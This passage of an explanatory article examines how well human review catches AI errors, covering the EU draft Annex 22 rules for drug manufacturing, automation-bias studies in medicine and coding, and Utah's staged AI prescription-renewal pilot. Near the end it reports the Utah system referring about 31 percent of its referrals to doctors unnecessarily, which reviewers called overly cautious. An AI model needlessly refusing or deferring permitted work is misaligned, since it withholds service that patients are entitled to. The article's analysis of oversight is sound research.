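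Under Clause 9.2, companies should consider letting a model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Suppose a model would be wrong about 700 of 10,000 vials, and 500 of those errors are among the 1,000 vials where its confidence is lowest. If a person decides those 1,000 instead, the model makes 200 errors on the other 9,000, and its error rate falls from 7 percent to 2.2 percent. The person then has to judge 1,000 difficult vials, half of which the model would have got wrong. Referral does not catch the other 200 errors, because the model's confidence was high on those vials.

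The draft also requires human work before the model goes into use. An expert in the manufacturing process must take responsibility for the description of the intended use and the acceptance criteria. Someone must also review which features influenced the model's decisions in the test. This could reveal, for instance, that the model rejects vials because of a shadow on the conveyor belt. To keep the test fair, people who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If a company is too small to separate the two groups, someone who has seen the data may work on the model only when paired with a colleague who has not.

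### A fault that approvers could not see

Bhandari describes how review of every output failed at a European drug company he advised. The company had built an AI tool to classify *deviations*, which are departures from its approved procedures. The tool read the incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and material for a plan to correct the problem and prevent it from recurring. The quality team had to approve every classification, and all of them looked reasonable.

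Later, the company compared the classifications from its different sites over several months. The tool had rated every deviation at one site low or medium risk, although some should have been high. That site did packaging, but the tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. It relied on terms from that data, such as "sterile", and when they were missing, it rated the incident low or at most medium.

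Nobody noticed sooner because the pattern was visible only to someone who looked at many results from one site together. Suppose that one deviation in ten is truly high risk. Even if the tool works perfectly, the chance of seeing no high-risk classification is 35 percent among 10 deviations, about 4 percent among 30, and about half a percent among 50. An approver who had seen 10 deviations, none of them classified as high risk, would have had little reason to worry.

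Even then, the pattern alone would not have shown whether the classifications were wrong, because a packaging site may really have fewer serious incidents than a sterile one. Someone had to look closely at the incidents themselves. Bhandari does not name the company or report how many classifications were wrong or whether they led to any harm. His account shows how a competent team can approve plausible errors one at a time, but not how common such failures are.

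Other parts of the draft would have been more likely than the approvals to catch this fault. Test results broken down by site could have exposed it before the packaging site began using the tool. Under clause 10.4, companies should regularly check whether the inputs still resemble those the model was meant for, and reports about packaging would probably have stood out. The "undecided" answer might not have helped, because a model can be confident when it wrongly rates an incident as minor. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

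### What may change before the draft becomes final

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. According to Pharmaceutical Online, EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft and in February expected to finish it in 2026. The software vendor Scilife reports that EMA's work plan set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final text to the European Commission. Until the annex is adopted, manufacturers have to follow the existing GMP rules, not the draft.

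The ban on generative AI in critical applications is the part most likely to change. Many respondents to the consultation wanted rules based on the risk of each use. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA group of inspectors responsible for the guidelines, said the drafters were considering such rules (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). These would depend on how a model affects patients and product quality and how a company can reduce the risk, rather than on whether the model always gives the same answer.

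EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence. In its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how reliably *guardrails*, meaning controls that block or flag bad outputs, can stop a language model's invented facts from affecting production. It also asked how much human review companies would still need if they used guardrails, and whether some critical decisions would remain too risky under any combination of the two. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns representatives of industry and professional associations, who had a stake in the answers, to lead the discussions on all six topics, including human oversight. EMA also invited academics and other regulators.

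The deviation case would be a good test for any new risk-based rule. A rule that allows language models in critical work if a person approves each output would rely on the kind of check that failed at that company. The drafters could also require companies to test a model separately at each site and compare its results over time.

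## How many AI errors do human reviewers catch?

Reviewers in experiments, like the approvers at the drug company, let plausible errors through. Where the catch rate can be calculated, they caught between about a fifth and three-fifths of the AI's errors. They also changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones, so review can add more errors than it removes.

### When review lowers the error rate

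Let *e* be the AI's error rate. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of its errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The *false override rate*, *h*, is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Then:

Error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

The errors she misses make up *e*(1 − *c*), and the correct answers she spoils make up (1 − *e*)*h*. Suppose she catches 80 percent of errors and spoils 2 percent of correct answers. Both rates are only illustrative. The table shows what she does to 10,000 outputs from systems of different quality:

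| AI's error rate | AI errors | Errors she misses | Correct answers she spoils | Errors after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 700 | 140 | 186 | 326 | 3.3% |
| About 2.4% | 244 | 49 | 195 | 244 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 198 | 218 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 200 | 202 | 2.0% |

The same reviewer more than halves the errors of the 93 percent system and more than doubles those of the 99 percent system. Review breaks even when she corrects as many answers as she spoils:

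*ec* = (1 − *e*)*h*, so *e* = *h* ÷ (*c* + *h*) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4 percent

As the AI approaches perfection, the error rate after review approaches *h*, because almost the only errors left are the reviewer's own.

This calculation treats a spoiled answer as being as bad as a missed error. But a pharmacist who wrongly questions a correct dose may only delay it by ten minutes, while missing a wrong dose could kill the patient. If a spoiled answer does *k* times as much harm as an AI error, the break-even point becomes *hk* ÷ (*c* + *hk*). When *k* is 0.1, the break-even point is about 0.25 percent, so even the 99 percent system is worth reviewing. When *k* is 10, it is 20 percent, and review does more harm than good even for the 93 percent system.

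A hospital therefore has to measure *c* and *h* with its own staff and cases, which takes more data than it might expect. The 93 percent system makes only about 70 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer catches 56 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 89 percent. The hospital would need 7,000 outputs from the 99 percent system to find as many errors, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each output.

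### How wrong advice changes decisions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how much AI predictions sway nurses and nursing students. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed the vital signs and lab results of ten patients and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They sometimes had no AI help, and at other times saw a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both.

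AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100 percent would mean that the ratings did not separate the two groups at all, and a larger fall would mean that participants worried more about the safe patients than about the emergencies.

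The notes made little difference when participants could also see a prediction, even when the notes highlighted data that contradicted it. Some of the misleading predictions were about patients whom participants had assessed easily without AI, so those cases were not too hard. However, nearly all the participants were students, so the study provides little evidence about how experienced nurses would have done.

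Radiologists with years of practice also follow wrong advice, though less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

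Those figures yield both of the reviewer's rates. An inexperienced radiologist caught about 20 percent of the wrong suggestions, and departed from about 20 percent of the correct ones. A study of doctors diagnosing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, allows a similar calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, the examiners made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final one. In 16 percent of cases they ended up wrong although the AI was right. The formula gives:

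| Reviewers | AI's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Error rate after review | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% | 51% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 30% | 25% | 19% | 36% | 43% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% | 28% |
| Barrett's oesophagus examiners | 15% | 36% | 19% | 26% | 34% |

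Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the suggestions, and only by about a point. The false override rates are much higher than the illustrative 2 percent, partly because neighbouring categories on the mammogram scale are hard to tell apart. Reviewers who only have to accept or reject a finished answer might wrongly override fewer correct ones. Among the Barrett's examiners, though, false overrides still did more damage than missed errors, so counting only that team's missed errors would have left out most of the problem.

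Experience protects reviewers from AI errors to varying degrees. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, with and without an AI that sometimes marked healthy vessels. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both conditions, though with so few readings the study could easily have missed a modest effect on them. Among the Barrett's examiners, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had confirmed.

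### Doctors given faulty chatbot advice

Language models write fluently, which may make their errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The advice was sound for half the doctors, but for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

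The doctors offered only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those offered faulty advice in three of their six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it was right in about 62 percent of the faulty ones. That is better than the radiologists did, but it overstates how often the doctors caught errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those right answers came from doctors who never read the faulty advice.

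*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of 72 doctors, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. Doctors who saw warning cues beside the model's advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Because both groups received the faulty advice, the trial shows that some of the harm was avoidable but not how much harm the advice did.

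Reviewers who read an image correctly may still follow bad advice about what to do next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested this in a simulation with radiology trainees. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee classified the breast image correctly, the trainee still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4 percent of cases. A hospital that audited only the classifications would have counted those cases as AI errors caught.

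Some of what looks like deference to AI is error that doctors would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, the doctor could see an AI assistant's running list of diagnoses, and in others the list was hidden. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see the list and 38.8 percent of the time if they could not.

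On those figures, about seven in ten of the wrong diagnoses that matched the AI's would have happened without it. The 17-point gap could also be chance, because the AI was wrong in too few consultations to rule that out. The assistant helped overall, with the right diagnosis among the doctor's top three in 74.6 percent of assisted consultations and 62.3 percent of the rest. The assistant's maker, Medsys AI, is among the researchers' listed affiliations. If the seven-in-ten estimate holds, doctors and AI find the same cases hard, so the doctors' check is only partly independent. A hospital that eliminated automation bias among its doctors would then still have a catch rate well below 100 percent.

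Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring about whether doctors copy an AI's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the visit with notes on patients who had not, and a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. The specialists were evidently not copying the chatbot's conclusions wholesale, but they could still have adopted an occasional wrong one without changing the overall pattern of their notes.

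### Overseeing a coding agent

Agents hand over finished work, so reviewers have to find errors in something they did not make. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people use an agent to write short Python programs. Each person completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

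Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the defective programs. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

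The catch rate ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest, so a reviewer's rate on one kind of error is a poor guide to her rate on another. It also rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, which could be because participants had seen their results in between or because they had more practice. Feedback was less effective in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), where an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients into two groups by how well they would respond to a treatment. Doctors treated the patients and saw results showing that both groups responded equally, yet they struggled to learn that the AI was wrong.

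### Why reviewers miss rare errors

In nearly all these experiments, the AI was wrong far more than 7 percent of the time. The coding agent had a defect in two-thirds of its tasks. If rare errors are harder to catch, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the laboratory.

In a classic study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of packed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, and when tools were rare, the volunteers often gave up in less time than it usually took to find one.

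If those figures held for a reviewer of AI outputs, she would catch 84 percent of errors when a tenth of the outputs are wrong, and 70 percent when a hundredth are. Undetected errors would fall from 1.6 to 0.3 percent of outputs, so cutting the AI's error rate to a tenth would cut undetected errors only to about a fifth. Better AI lowers the catch rate but usually still leaves fewer undetected errors. They can increase, however, if a small improvement in the AI makes reviewers much less careful. If the AI's error rate fell from 7 to 5 percent while the catch rate fell from 80 to 70 percent, undetected errors would rise from 1.4 to 1.5 percent of outputs.

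False overrides probably become rarer too. In follow-up experiments in 2007, Wolfe and other colleagues found that rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to report a target, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. A hospital that keeps using last year's value of *h* for an improved AI could therefore overestimate the harm its reviewers cause.

Even trained readers miss more cancers when few of the images they read show cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms as a separate set, so that half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

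An earlier laboratory study, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur et al., 2003), varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2 and 28 percent and found no significant effect on readers' accuracy, which seems to conflict with the mammogram study. But it measured accuracy by how well readers ranked abnormal images above normal ones. A reader who becomes more reluctant to call anything abnormal can miss more disease while ranking the images just as well. The mammogram study is the better guide to clinical practice because whether a cancer is missed depends on how abnormal an image must look before the reader flags it.

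Both groups of experts were looking for disease, but a reviewer of AI outputs does not know what the error will look like, and the AI has already given her an answer. The coding study is closer to this situation. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and catch rates before and after a visible failure were otherwise about the same, so the finding needs repeating on a larger scale.

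The alertness that follows a failure may wear off very quickly. A system with a 7 percent error rate produces an average of about 13 correct outputs between errors, and one with a 1 percent error rate produces 99. A regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described this loss of alertness: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem gets worse as machines improve. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part, and must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

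A human operator is badly placed to monitor an automated system or to take over from it. People cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and the machine now does the routine work on which the operator used to practise. The situations in which she has to step in are also unusual, so she needs more skill than before. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than that person does. If the machine processes more information than she can, and faster, she can only judge whether its answer looks acceptable.

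A hospital may find that a pharmacist who calculated doses by hand for twenty years before using a dosing system catches many of its errors, and conclude that review works. But that result is weak evidence of how well her successor will do, since the successor may never have calculated a dose outside an examination. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

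One result of the coding study fits her argument. Participants who rated themselves advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Being able to do the job themselves seems to help reviewers, but they stop exercising that ability once the agent does the job for them. One interviewee said this about their own coding. The study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and it did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that skills declined. Other researchers have found signs of such a decline among endoscopists who work with AI.

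Bainbridge wrote about operators who had once run their plants by hand. Her argument applies less well to tasks that no person could do unaided, such as ranking a million compounds, because there is no earlier skill to lose.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

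Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Since the AI's error rate was 27 percent on both tasks, the difference must come from the catch rate and the false override rate. On the bird task, review removed 17 points of error, so reviewers must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel review task, it added 4 points, so they must have changed at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have no good way to tell when the AI has misclassified one.

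In medical studies too, the result depends on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, which suggests that the doctors who had it did not make full use of it. The trial used a model that is now old, and newer ones may be even further ahead of doctors on such written cases.

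In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a large net gain over working without the AI. But when they rejected the AI's advice, they were right in only 33 of 104 cases. Junior residents were right in 8 of 48. A clinic could reasonably let junior residents use the AI for advice without relying on them to catch its mistakes.

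Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, although far fewer of the experiments covered creative work. One likely reason is that creative work can be divided, with the AI producing drafts and the person choosing and reshaping them. The peptide search was divided similarly, with the algorithm proposing molecules, experts choosing among them, and laboratory tests checking the experts' choices.

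## How is AI checked in patient care?

Some medical AI acts without human review of its answers, even though it is right less than 93 percent of the time on important measures. In other settings, a doctor still looks at every case. Four arrangements have enough of a record to compare: two readers in breast screening, recommendations that a clinician can review, devices that act alone, and a staged release in Utah, where doctors check an AI system's first prescription renewals before it works without them.

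### Two readers in breast screening

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they read independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then decide the difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

In arbitration, someone takes another look at only the cases on which the two readers disagree, so the programme doesn't have to accept either many false alarms or many missed cancers. Suppose each reader flags 80 percent of cancers and 4 percent of healthy women, and their errors are independent. If the programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, it misses only 4 percent of cancers but recalls 7.8 percent of healthy women. If it recalls only women whom both flag, it recalls almost no healthy women but misses 36 percent of cancers.

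Two people reading the same mammogram still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German screening programme detected about 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Some of the rest were probably invisible on the mammogram or grew after it was taken.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over most of the second reader's work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support, so they were not checking it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* brings together the final results:

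| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If standard practice is two readings per woman, the average fell to about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten women had only one reader.

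Cancers that appear between screenings, called *interval cancers*, are the best sign of what screening missed. The trial showed that AI-supported reading did not lead to meaningfully more interval cancers, but it did not show a reduction. The true effect could plausibly range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the trial calculated it as cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if no interval cancer is prevented. Per 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 140 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 21. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have made them ill. An expert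 panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the more hopeful view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The single radiologist who reads low-scoring mammograms still has cancers to find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the AI version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers in a set of past mammograms. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9 percent would have gone to one radiologist. Together with MASAI's detection rate, these figures suggest about one detectable cancer per thousand low-scoring mammograms, compared with about one in 20 high-scoring ones. Readers miss more when cancers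 are rare, so a programme that adopts this rule should check how well its radiologists read low-scoring mammograms. A newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers.

### When a double check is not two checks

Hospitals also use double checks when nurses give high-risk medicines. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. But in practice, the first nurse often shows the second a filled syringe and says what it should contain.

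Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, only about 1 percent of doses got an independent one. In nearly all the other cases, the second nurse already knew the expected answer, and errors were not significantly less common with those checks than with a single nurse. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose by choice. Nurses may pay more attention to checks they choose to make, but the doses they chose may also have differed in other ways.

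In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, all the pairs of nurses noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 percent of nurses working alone. An error in a weight-based dose was noticed by 33 percent of pairs and 9 percent of single nurses, a difference that could be due to chance. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), found too little good evidence to say that double checks reduce errors.

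A doctor who sees an AI's answer before forming her own may be influenced by it, much like the nurse who is shown the syringe. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore record the doctor's answer before showing her the AI's, at least in a sample of cases.

### What happens to skill without the AI

Doctors also have to stay skilled enough to notice when the AI is wrong. In colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may become cancer, while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients with AI and 40.4 percent without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients developed cancer.

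*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. If lost skill caused the whole decline, about six more patients in every hundred would leave with an undetected adenoma whenever the AI was unavailable.

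The study cannot establish that, because it compared two periods, did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients examined without AI may have differed from those examined earlier, and changes in workload could also have affected detection. The result is still a good reason for clinics to keep measuring doctors' performance without AI, particularly if they expect doctors to manage when it fails.

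### Recommendations that a clinician can review

American law gives some software an exemption from medical device regulation if a clinician can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
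- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

A program that recommends a lower dose might not count as a medical device if it shows the doctor the patient's kidney results and the guideline it applied. If it showed only the dose, the doctor would have no reasoning to review. Software that reads mammograms is a device even if it shows in full how it reached its result.

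FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares developers from adding pointless alternatives, but doctors must rely more on their own knowledge because they have no second option to compare. Urgent decisions remain a problem under the exemption, since a doctor may not have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

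The law requires that review be possible, but it does not ensure that review happens or works. In the Ohio State experiment with nurses, highlighting the relevant data made little difference once participants could see the AI's prediction. A clinician also cannot judge a model's overall accuracy from one patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it and measured an *area under the curve* of 0.63. This means that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would give the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An urgent warning system like this would probably not qualify for the exemption, but it illustrates a limit of reviewing recommendations one at a time. Each alert might come with sensible-looking reasons, even though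 the alerts as a whole were poor.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reports that human review reduced false statements from language models by 85 to 95 percent. But only 7 of its 44 studies covered human review, and the studies measured errors too differently to combine their results. The reported reductions are also far higher than the catch rates in experiments that planted plausible errors, so a hospital should not assume that its own reviewers will do as well.

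### Devices that act alone

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI test for diabetic eye disease. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a specialist reviewing the images first.

Automated external defibrillators have worked alone for much longer. These are the devices in airports and offices that analyse the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and decide whether to advise an electric shock. The international standard IEC 60601-2-4 sets minimum performance on recorded heart rhythms without interference. Both kinds of device can fall below 93 percent:

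| Device | Measure | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Eye test | Sensitivity in its main trial | 87.2% |
| Eye test | Specificity in its main trial | 90.7% |
| Defibrillator | Sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart pumping | Must exceed 90% |
| Defibrillator | Sensitivity for certain very fast rhythms | Must exceed 75% |
| Defibrillator | Specificity for rhythms that should not be shocked | Must exceed 95% |

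The eye trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and the test met the targets the FDA had agreed to in advance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have the disease. At the trial's rates, the test would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer 84 of the 900 without the disease, so about half of its referrals would be unnecessary. A specialist's examination would correct those false alarms at modest cost. The 13 missed patients are the greater worry, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and a test the next year gives the clinic another chance to find it.

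Poor access to specialists strengthens the case. When FDA authorised the test, it noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. If only half of the 100 patients with the disease would otherwise see a specialist, even a perfect specialist would find 50 cases. The AI test would refer 87, and if 70 percent of those patients went to their appointments, 61 would reach a specialist. The argument fails where nearly every patient already gets a good eye examination, or where patients cannot get the follow-up appointment.

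Cardiac arrest leaves no time for human review of a defibrillator's analysis. Without resuscitation, a person's chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with every minute before a shock. Waiting two minutes for a doctor to confirm the rhythm could easily do more harm than the device's errors. The device also repeats its analysis every couple of minutes, so it may detect a rhythm it missed at first. The standard requires higher specificity than sensitivity partly because an unnecessary shock can be dangerous and interrupts chest compressions.

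On many defibrillators, a bystander has to press the button that delivers the shock. She can't read a heart rhythm and isn't expected to. Her job is to look and make sure that no one is touching the patient, which the device can't detect. This works because the designers gave her a check she can make.

### Utah's staged release of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

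The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot change the dose or start a new medicine, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The list of about 190 eligible medicines excludes controlled substances.

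Doctors withdraw in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Can they prevent a wrong renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Yes |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Only if they reach the patient or pharmacy in time |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Rarely |

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor in any phase.

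Press accounts describe the phases differently. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that phase two will involve a 10 percent sample. With about 190 medicines on the list, 250 patients is little more than one per medicine. Even if doctors found no harmful errors among those patients, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 1.2 percent by the rule of three. The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before the next phase begins.

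Phase three would be a weak way to find rare errors. If the system issued 1,000 renewals a month and 5 were harmful, a 5 percent sample would include at least one harmful renewal in only about 23 percent of months. A 10 percent sample would include one in about 41 percent. In either case, the reviewer would still have to recognise the error.

#### The results so far

Fierce Healthcare found the programme still in phase one after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewers thought 69 percent of those referrals were appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious. The state described such caution as welcome in a new system, in a results sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

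The state also reports that at least one of two doctors agreed with the AI's renewals in 97 percent of cases. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. As reported, second doctors saw only these disagreements, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctronic could get a fairer figure by also having second doctors review a random sample of the renewals that first doctors approved.

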